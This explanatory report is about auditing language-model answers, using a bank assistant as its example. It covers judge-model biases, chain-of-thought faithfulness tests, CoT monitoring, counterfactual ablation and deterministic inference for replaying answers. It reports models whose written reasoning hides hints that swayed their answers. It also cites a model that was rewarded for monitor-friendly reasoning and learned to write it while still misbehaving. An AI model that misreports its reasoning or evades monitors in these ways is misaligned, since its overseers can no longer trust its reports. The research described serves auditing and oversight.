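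A language model that judges answers side by side may favour an answer because it comes first or because it comes second. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) showed three judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts conflicted for 25.3% of pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with Qwen3-4B and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B. These are small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. The remedy is to have the model judge each pair twice, once in each order.

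Scoring one answer at a time avoids that problem but has others. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order in which a rubric lists the possible scores influences the score a judge gives. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to a rubric's levels without changing the descriptions, then converted the results back. The reversal did not improve agreement with the original scores in any of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it affected every judge to some degree.

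The choice of judge also affects leniency. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether answers were accurate. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered it by 28.9. A judge that is equally lenient with every candidate still picks the same winner, but it would let more answers through a release check with a pass mark.

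Operators usually validate a judge by how well its scores match human labels overall, but a judge that does well on this measure can still be poor at picking the best answer. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. The judge's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of comparisons, which left the choice to the tie-breaking rule. In a separate test with two candidates, having the judge compare the answers directly raised the share of the possible improvement from 21.1% to 61.2%,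 though it reintroduced the risk of position bias.

Agreement with human labels is weak evidence for another reason. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), scorers blind to the quality under test still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public collections.

### Criteria, rubrics and preference data

A judge model's separate scores for accuracy, clarity and tone may not explain its overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked four judge models to compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict. The five scores left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts unexplained. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the figure was 71% when the model reasoned first and about 90% when it did not. All four models are now old, and the figures may differ for current ones.

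The bank's selector avoids this fault because it calculates the total entirely from the criteria. But Feuer and colleagues also found that scores on most criteria rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.93. If the bank's three scores mostly reflect one general impression, its weights hardly matter, and "B won on clarity" describes the arithmetic but explains little about the answer. The bank can check this by correlating the scores in its log. It can also rewrite answer A more clearly without changing the facts and see whether the accuracy score changes. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) introduced a systematic version of that test, which alters answers along named attributes to see what reverses a reward model's preference. For some pairs of answers, the method finds no alteration that does so.

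A rubric of yes-or-no checks gives the judge less room for interpretation. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade reports on security weaknesses in simulated cloud systems. They knew the right verdicts because they had planted the faults themselves, and a report passed only if the judge answered "yes" to every check. Correct reports passed 96% to 98% of the time with hand-written checks, but only 2% to 8% of the time with checks written by a model, because those checks required things that weren't part of the task. Changing the judge made a difference of only a few percentage points.

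This seems to contradict Vaugrante and Hagendorff, but the choice of judge probably matters less as the rubric becomes more specific. When Asgari and colleagues tried a vague scale from 1 to 5 with a pass mark of 5, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports and Claude Opus passed 79.2%.

Checks of this kind allow an exact account of a verdict. If an answer fails three checks, each of the three receives a third of the responsibility for the verdict. Asgari and colleagues prove that this equal split is the Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result. A check's share is the proportion of all possible orderings of the checks in which it is the first to fail the answer. Adding up the shares over many answers with known verdicts shows which checks catch faults and which reject good work. Because the method takes each "yes" or "no" from the judge as given, it explains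 the rubric's part in the verdict but not the judge's.

Rubrics also need version numbers. When Asgari and colleagues had a model review a hand-written rubric, the model added requirements, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. A revision like this could change which answer wins even if the model, judge and weights stayed the same.

Another approach is to examine the data reward models learn from, which is mostly people's choices between two answers. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) analysed seven such datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few features, and had a language model describe each feature. They then estimated how each feature related to people's votes, holding length constant. On Chat Arena, where members of the public vote, headings, lists and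 bold text were associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and refusals with one 31 points lower.

Preferences vary between collections of human votes. Reddit users liked jokes and informal language, while annotators in two other collections did not. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people favoured wordier answers in all three collections it compared, but that bold and italic text had almost no effect on their choices in one of them. The formats a scorer rates highly may therefore depend on whose votes its developer used.

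The features that Movva and colleagues found recovered about two thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing. They correlate with voters' choices but may not have caused them. They can suggest why a scorer tends to score lists highly, but not why it gave answer B 0.90 for clarity. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds similar features into the scorer, which would bring the explanation closer to the individual score. But GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of those features, so an auditor would have to check that the descriptions match the features.

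### The cost of the rejected answers

With four candidates of 300 tokens each, the model writes 1,200 tokens and the system discards 900. Writing the candidates in parallel saves time, but Jacobson and colleagues give three reasons a larger batch can still take longer: some answers may have to wait on a busy server, the batch isn't finished until its longest answer is, and writing more answers at once can slow down the writing of each token.

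The user sees nothing until the selector has chosen, as with a release check on the complete answer. At 50 tokens per second, writing the four answers in parallel raises the time to first token to at least six seconds, plus scoring time. Scoring four answers separately takes four calls to the judge, while comparing every pair in both orders takes twelve.

Systems can save some of this by stopping early. Jacobson and colleagues propose generating one batch and adding a second only if it is likely to be worth the cost. If the best answer so far stands at *u* on their scale from 0 to 1, then N more answers improve it on average by

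N / (N + 1) − u + u^(N+1) / (N + 1)

Four more answers add about 0.31 when *u* is 0.5, but only 0.02 when it is 0.9. In simulations with no penalty for delay, the method matched best-of-40 with about 10% fewer generations. When delay was also penalized, the combined saving ranged from zero to 28%, depending on the size of the penalty and how strongly delay grew with batch size. Jacobson and colleagues have not tried the method on a live server. Other stopping rules also look promising. *BEACON* (2025) kept the same accuracy with fewer samples, and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports lower costs with little or no loss of accuracy in many cases.

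Early stopping adds another output decision to the trace. The rule proposed by Jacobson and colleagues uses the time taken by the first batch, and makes a second batch less likely when the server is slow. Two customers with the same question could then get answers from pools of different sizes because one asked at a busy time. To replay that decision, an auditor needs the size of each batch, the measured delay and the operator's cost settings.

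## Asking the model to explain its own answer

A selector's log can show why the bank's system sent one answer and rejected another, but not why the model wrote "No charge". The easiest way to look for that reason is to ask the model. Anyone can do this, and the reply arrives in seconds and usually sounds sensible.

### Reasons given before the answer and after it

A model writes its chain of thought before it answers, and every token feeds into the tokens that follow, so the reasoning can affect the answer. If the customer asks afterwards, "Why did you say there was no charge?", the model's explanation can't have caused the original answer. The model generates a likely explanation from the conversation so far, much as it might for somebody else's answer. Another model may in fact have written the answer, if the system used a fallback or ChatGPT's router switched models.

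An explanation given afterwards can still be right, and a chain of thought can be wrong. Coming first makes it possible for the reasoning to have shaped the answer, but the model may have been heading for that answer anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Its steps are causally relevant, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the answer.
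- The answer depends on the reasoning, and not on something else that the reasoning merely justifies.
- It is complete, meaning that it names every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
- It is sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law. They hold this condition more loosely, since a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

Suppose the assistant wrote in its chain of thought that this customer owes nothing because the catalogue lets borrowers repay at any time. If the model would have written "No" regardless of the catalogue's contents, because it was instructed to be reassuring, the chain of thought fails the first two conditions. If both the catalogue and the instruction influenced the answer, it fails the third.

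Barez and colleagues suspect that such gaps result from how current models work. A model processes many things in parallel and can reach one answer by several routes, while its written reasoning presents one step after another. Many researchers still treat this text as a record of the computation. In a survey of 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, 21.7% based a method or a safety argument on that assumption, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. An AI model sorted most of the papers from excerpts, so the overall figure is approximate.

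### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

Nobody knows all the real causes of an ordinary answer, so researchers introduce a known one. They add a hint to a question, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, as Barez and colleagues recount. They arranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their reasoning never mentioned the pattern and justified whichever option they had picked. The online commentary *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes the result as rejecting the naive picture in which the question leads to the reasoning, which then leads to the answer.

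Both models are long obsolete. In 2025 Anthropic tested two newer ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason at length. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends that study. Anthropic's researchers inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers a broad range of exam subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. When a hint influenced an answer, Claude's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length and detail are no sign that an account is complete. Further reinforcement learning improved the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

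Young ran the test on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor believed in that option, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that someone had obtained the answer key without authorisation. The measure is:

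faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

An answer counted as influenced if it differed from the first run and matched the hint. Across 41,832 runs, the five hints made of text influenced 10,276 answers. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning in each depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to three other AI judges. These are the percentages for seven of the models:

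| Model | Keywords, then three judges | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8 | 74.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5 | 56.3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Changing the judge moves Qwen3.5-27B from first place in the table to fifth. For the professor hint, the overall rate was 53.9% by one method and 97.3% by the other, probably because a keyword search accepts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning then gives a different reason for the answer. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in another test that Barez and colleagues cite, and 74.8% here. Young attributes the gap with Anthropic's figure to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. A faithfulness rate therefore means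 little without knowing which hint, model version and judge were used.

Differences between hints are more useful to an auditor than the averages. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the reasoning acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, but the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%. Ordinary social pressure, which a bank's customers apply all the time, therefore seems more likely to go unmentioned. Whether the hint helps or harms also matters. Young cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Because Young's own hints all pointed to wrong answers, his rates may be too high for everyday cases in which a remark or a document pushes the model towards the right answer.

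By a rough keyword count, the hint also appeared far more often in the chains of thought (87.5%) than in the answers that followed (28.6%). For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. Either way, a bank that stored only the answers would lose most of these mentions.

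### Incomplete or unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Any short description of a vast parallel computation has to omit things, and omitting the hint does not make the rest false.

Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and a later version of their paper also covers reasoning models. The usual method flagged at least 80% of the three models' chains of thought as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to the flagged chains. In one, they made the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could examine contained a step that affected the answer. But this is a weak test of faithfulness, since a chain can contain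 such a step and still leave out whatever tipped the answer.

Their other experiment gave each model more chances to mention the hint. They drew 128 samples per question and calculated the probability that at least one of *k* explanations would mention it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here *n* is the number of samples that switched to the hinted answer, *c* is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) counts the ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With 16 tries and the professor hint, Gemma reached almost 0.9, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra tries hardly helped.

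The rise shows that some omissions are due to chance, but it is weaker evidence about any one explanation. A model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 tries. An auditor who can resample should collect the reasons from many runs, because each run may reveal a different one. The customer gets only one explanation, and if it names the catalogue but omits the instruction to be reassuring, it misleads her, whether the researchers call it incomplete or unfaithful.

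### Tasks that need written reasoning

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised another objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (August 2025), which treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model doesn't need a scratchpad to follow a hint such as "the answer is A", so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear there. But if a model has to use the scratchpad to work something out, that reasoning should be visible.

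METR found a flaw in a test that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The test used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right without using the clue, either by guessing or on a second attempt. METR replaced them with maths problems that the model had got wrong ten times out of ten. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a software developer's note that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

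METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have used the clue without written reasoning. Only three plausibly contained neither a mention of the clue nor the steps of working it out. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, the models did not do so reliably, even with complex clues. In one of METR's invented examples, a chain of thought attributes a sum to a dream, then carries it out correctly. This passes the looser test, which accepts the steps alone, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know where the figure came from.

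METR also built a detector, an AI model that read the solver's reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the solver had used one. It caught 99.3% of the solutions that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. But if only one answer in a hundred relied on a clue, about four in five of the answers it flagged would be false alarms.

Later results broadly agree. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) tested 11 models, some of them recent, from six developers. When given a simple hint, every model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint more often than it chose that option with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required calculation, it was never more than 5 points. Dhoot concedes that a model may ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it.

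Dhoot then measured how much each model needed its scratchpad by subtracting its accuracy when answering immediately from its accuracy with written reasoning. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models learn to do more without written reasoning, fewer tasks will require them to write it down. Models usually mentioned the hints they could have followed silently, and the rate of unmentioned use stayed below 30% in every combination of model and task. Because the tasks did not require them to mention these hints, further training could remove the habit. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor, and the model learned to write such reasoning while continuing to misbehave.

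The chain of thought may have played no part in the answer to the bank's early-repayment question. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) found that written reasoning helped substantially only with mathematics, logic and algorithms, and looking up whether a fee applies is none of these. The chain of thought should be more informative if the customer asks how much interest she would save by overpaying £300 a month for eleven years. Even then, *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a test showing that a model relies on its reasoning does not prove that it relies on nothing else.

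### Reasoning that users cannot read

Developers of the leading commercial models often hide the full chain of thought from users or replace it with a shorter summary. They do this to prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's outputs (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, *The Distillation Game*, 2026). Summaries only partly prevent this, since Allouah and colleagues were able to transfer some ability to another model from summaries alone. Summaries can also omit reasons that appear in the chain of thought, so if one doesn't mention the instruction to be reassuring, an auditor can't tell whether the chain of thought mentioned it.

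Anthropic blocks requests for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to repeat their reasoning word for word or to write their full chain of thought to an outside file. It says users can still ask for an explanation, with questions such as "why did you do that?" A bank that uses these models can therefore get an explanation written after the answer, but not the raw reasoning that came before the answer.

Developers do read the raw reasoning text themselves, but they have become less sure of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's and that alignment audits need methods beyond reading it. Astra also uses looped Transformers, which run the same network layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about the precedent, because other companies might take the design further until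 nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

### Removing the stated reason

An auditor can check a stated reason without seeing the model's reasoning. She has the model answer the recorded request many times, with and without the factor it named. This counterfactual test works like the ablation of lines in Grok's system prompt, except that the auditor uses the model's explanation to choose what to remove.

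Suppose the assistant says it relied on the passage about variable-rate mortgages. The auditor runs four versions of the request 200 times each. The results here are invented.

| Version of the request | Replies of "no charge" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 60 | 30% |
| Without the variable-rate passage | 8 | 4% |
| Without an unrelated passage of the same length | 58 | 29% |
| Without the instruction to be reassuring | 24 | 12% |

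The stated reason passes the test. Removing the passage cuts the error rate by 26 percentage points, and the third version shows that shortening the prompt doesn't have the same effect. But the explanation was incomplete, because the assistant never mentioned the instruction, and removing that cuts the error rate by 18 points. The two reductions add up to 44 points, more than the 30 there were to remove. Many of the errors therefore needed both causes, so the bank can't assign each cause a separate share of the blame.

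The test is cheap. Generating 800 answers of 300 tokens each takes 240,000 tokens, plus the cost of reading the prompt each time. Young paid $48.99 to have Claude Sonnet 4 judge 10,276 chains of thought, or about half a cent each. At that price, judging all 800 answers would cost less than $4, and a simple search for "no charge", which is free, might be enough.

The bank needs only ordinary access to the model, and the test can cover anything in the input, such as documents, instructions, the customer's wording or the order of the passages. It cannot cover the old customer-service transcripts the bank trained its model on, because their influence is in the weights. It also covers only the factors somebody thinks to check and, like ablating prompt lines, can miss a cause when something else would produce the same effect.

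A variant edits the chain of thought instead of the request. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still answered 12, so the step had little effect on the answer. When such a deletion does change an answer, it is unclear whether the step mattered or the edited text was so unlike the model's own writing that the model behaved unpredictably.

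### Tracing the computation inside the model

Some false explanations would pass any test of the inputs. In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues also describe, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and traced how these contributed to the answer. Some features worked like a lookup table, such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, while others did calculations. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup.

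Changing the numbers wouldn't have exposed this, because both methods give 95 for 36 plus 59 and 96 for 37 plus 59. The researchers had to look inside the model to tell the methods apart. In another case from the same work, a prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, and tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to that answer. A counterfactual test could have shown that the hint mattered, but not how the model had built the derivation around it.

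Tracing is much more demanding and covers far less. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which a bank has with an open-weight model but not with one it rents through an interface. Barez and colleagues report that the detailed methods need extensive computation, scale poorly to the largest models and are hard to interpret even for experts. Most analyse one token at a time, whereas a step in an argument runs over many words. Suppressing a feature to test its role can also alter more than the researcher intended. Methods that need less computation give only a coarse picture or find correlations rather than causes. To reduce the computation needed, Barez and colleagues propose training a second model to recognise reasoning that played no part in the answer, though they leave open whether it would learn anything meaningful.

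### Using the explanation in an audit

Barez and colleagues defend holding a model's explanations to a stricter standard than a loan officer's, even though people also give reasons that aren't the real ones. They argue that in serious matters others can check a person's account against documents, whereas developers often present a chain of thought with no such check. They add that developers are allowed to inspect a model, which nobody may do with a loan officer's brain.

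An auditor should therefore treat a model's explanation as a hypothesis. If the assistant names the variable-rate passage, she can try removing that passage first instead of testing every paragraph in the prompt. She can label the explanation "stated by the model, untested" until she has a result to record. If the test supports the explanation, the bank can tell the customer that a passage about another type of mortgage contributed to the wrong answer, and cite the test as evidence.

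Auditors should give less weight to what the explanation leaves out than to what it contains. The instruction to be reassuring may still have mattered even if the chain of thought never mentions it, as it did in the invented test. If the chain of thought says that the customer seems anxious and would like to hear "no", the auditor should first test whether this affected the answer.

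## Reproducing an answer from its record

To confirm that the recorded model and inputs produced the sentence one customer received, an auditor would like to run the bank's request once and get the same words back. Running it 200 times shows only how often the assistant's answer includes "no charge".

In practice, answers still vary when the temperature is set to 0, because of the way computers add numbers. That setting should make an answer reproducible, since the software then always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random.

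### Sums that depend on their order

Models calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250, since the format has no room for the remaining 3.4. The computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In the following sums, 1e20 means a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

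0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first sum, rounding removes the 0.1 before the subtraction. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example, in which eight numbers that should add up to zero produced 102 different totals when the lab shuffled their order.

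When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result each time. The small programs that do this work, called kernels, add in a fixed order for an input of a given size. Many engineers had blamed parallel processing for differences between runs, because a graphics processor does thousands of calculations at once, and the order of addition would vary by chance if each part added its result as soon as it finished.

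The size of the input varies because a server processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the number in the batch depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in its batch, the kernel splits it between two processing units to keep both busy, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each unit takes whole rows and adds from left to right, which gives ((a + b) + c) + d. The bank's customer can therefore get a slightly different calculation because other people were using the server, even though the calculation doesn't use their questions.

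At temperature 0, a tiny change in scores matters only when two tokens are almost tied. If "No" scores 18.31 and "Usually" scores 18.30, a change of 0.02 in one score can reverse their order. In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in five open-weight models. For Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, the rate was 0.48%. If that rate held at every step, about three in four 300-token answers would diverge somewhere.

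Once two runs of the same request differ by a token, their texts diverge, because every token depends on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but for hardly any between the first difference and the second.

### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

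Thinking Machines Lab gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers. The most common appeared 78 times, so a single rerun would have had less than an 8% chance of reproducing even that one.

All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace. There, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, so this first split did not affect accuracy. The eight answers can account for at most eight of the 80 versions, so at least 72 versions gave Queens and diverged later.

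The lab then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add each row in the same order regardless of how many requests are in the batch. The hardest part was attention, the step in which the model weighs the earlier tokens. In standard kernels, the number of pieces a text is divided into varies with the load, so a text of 1,000 tokens may be divided into four equal pieces. The lab fixed the size of a piece instead, so the same text always splits into three pieces of 256 tokens and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

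The lab measured how much batch invariance slowed a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. On one graphics processor, generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with a first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after the lab improved the attention kernel. The lab had not tried hard to make the kernels fast.

### Adoption and measured slowdowns

SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models on a server, have since added a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of its three attention kernels. In one set of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one.

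SGLang also lets the operator give each request a seed, a number from which the software generates the "random" noise used in sampling. The same seed and the same scores always lead to the same token. An operator can therefore use a temperature above 0 to vary the wording and still replay each answer.

vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the program's documentation, still describes the feature as a beta version. The operator turns it on with one setting, which disables some optimisations and may reduce speed. How much speed it costs depends heavily on the test:

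| Test | Normal mode | Batch-invariant mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: time for 1,000 short answers | 26 s | 42 s | 1.6 |
| Gond and colleagues: median time per request, 12 requests per second | 2.15 s | 4.64 s | 2.2 |
| Gond and colleagues: the same, 18 requests per second | 2.84 s | 10.6 s | 3.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues: one generation step for 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms | 4.6 |

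Gond's figures show that load matters, because a slower server clears its queue more slowly and customers at busy times also wait longer for the requests ahead of theirs. Gond and Zhao were presenting rival methods and had an interest in showing a large slowdown, while LMSYS was presenting its own product. The slowdown may also be shrinking, since *Detent* (2026) claims batch-invariant serving "at Near-Stock Speed".

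Besides varying the batch size, a server may read a long prompt in several chunks or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang gave exactly the same scores under such changes. Three of the four configurations passed every test with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with Gemma 3 4B.

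vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3, so an operator should check that list before relying on the mode. Qin and colleagues add that a mismatch in scores need not be a bug, and a small one will often leave the chosen token unchanged. The reuse of stored calculations is still a practical problem for the bank, which puts the same system prompt in front of every question. On the day of the answer, the server had probably stored its calculations for that prompt. A replay months later would start without them.

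Qin and colleagues built their own engine to remove these differences and proved, under stated assumptions, that scheduling and storage cannot change the scores. The engine matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the normal modes of both programs.

### Making only some requests reproducible

A batch-invariant mode slows down every user's requests, even though most users don't need to reproduce an old answer. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 had to be deterministic, SGLang ran the whole batch in its slower mode and the total fell to about 415.

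LLM-42 lets the developer mark individual requests as deterministic. The server first writes a few dozen tokens with the fast kernels, then recalculates them in a block of fixed size so that it always adds numbers in the same order. If the two versions agree, the server releases the tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the text up to the last match, takes the next token from the recalculation and continues from there. With one marked request among 11, the server produced 911 tokens per second. When every request was marked, it redid at most 11% of tokens. A customer whose request is marked would see the answer arrive in bursts, because the server checks each block before releasing any of its tokens.

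Chu and colleagues reduce the checking further. By the half-margin rule, rounding can change the chosen token only if its lead over the runner-up is no more than twice the largest change in any score. Their software therefore recalculates only the steps where the lead is small. These made up 18.6% of steps for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.1% for Qwen2.5 14B, but 49.5% for a model trained to reason at length. They choose the threshold for a small lead by testing each model, and the smallest threshold that restored identical answers in those tests may miss a rare case elsewhere.

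Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and fix the batch size, filling empty places with dummy tokens. The generation step took 32.6 milliseconds with this method, compared with 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels. The method suits large jobs that keep the server full, but it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when only one request was active and the batch had more than 64 places.

With any of these methods, the operator has to choose which answers to make reproducible before the system writes them. The bank could mark every question about fees, but it can't make last month's unmarked answer reproducible.

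### What an exact replay needs

*EigenAI* (2026), which describes a commercial service that settles disputes by running a request again, treats the output as a function of five inputs: model, hardware architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings. For an assistant like the bank's, each of these covers several items:

- **Weights.** The exact version, including the number format, because operators often store weights with fewer digits to save memory.
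- **Software.** The versions of the serving program, kernels and compiler, with their settings. If a grammar engine enforced the format, its version and the schema belong here too.
- **Hardware.** The type of graphics processor, how many there were and how the operator divided the model between them.
- **The full prompt as sent.** The system prompt, earlier turns, stored memories and the customer's message.
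- **Retrieved documents.** The text of each passage and the order in which the model received them. A link to the product catalogue isn't enough, because the bank may have rewritten the page.
- **Tool results.** What each tool returned at the time, such as the customer's balance. Calling the tool again would return today's balance, and some tools take actions, such as sending a letter, that nobody wants to repeat.
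- **Sampling.** The temperature, other settings and seed, with the seed tied to the request and not to its place in the batch.

The hardware is probably the hardest item to keep. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which costs little to store. But an operator that replaces its processors may be unable to reproduce answers generated on the old ones. Neither Zhao's nor Qin's guarantee covers a different type of processor.

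This list is not enough for some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. Qin and colleagues note that some designs limit how many tokens a sub-network accepts, so other requests in the batch can affect the calculation itself. Fixing the order of the sums would not be enough to reproduce an answer from such a model.

### Customers of hosted models

A bank that rents a closed model through an interface can record the prompt, retrieved passages, tool results and its own settings. The provider holds the weights and chooses the software, the hardware and how requests are batched. The provider may not accept a seed, and may have withdrawn the model by the time a customer complains. The bank can still send the old request to the current model, but if the answer differs, it can't conclude anything about the original answer.

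Such a bank has to keep the exact output its customer saw for as long as the law or its own policy requires. An operator that can replay exactly could in principle store the inputs and a short fingerprint of the answer, then regenerate the text and check it against the fingerprint. A customer of a hosted model who kept only the fingerprint could verify someone else's copy of the answer but could not recover the text.

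### Checking a recorded answer without regenerating it

An auditor who can't reproduce an answer exactly may still be able to test whether the claimed model wrote it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) runs a trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the recorded answer together. The copy processes the whole text in one pass and calculates the scores at every position, which is quicker than generating the answer again.

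The method relies on a common way of sampling, in which software adds random noise to each token's score, multiplied by the temperature, and picks the highest total. With the original seed, the auditor can generate the same noise and see which token her copy would have picked. At each position she calculates

δ = total of the token her copy picks − total of the recorded token

Suppose the totals after adding the noise are 5.2 for "No", 5.1 for "Usually" and 2.0 for "Yes". If the recorded word is "No", δ is 0. If it is "Usually", δ is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it is "Yes", δ is 3.2, and a wrong seed, a different model or an altered record becomes more likely.

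In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues could tell almost perfectly when a provider had used a version of the model compressed to four bits per weight by averaging δ over 300 tokens. They typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a less drastic compression that affected only the model's stored calculations. The check is therefore more informative for a provider's service over a week than for one short reply to a bank customer.

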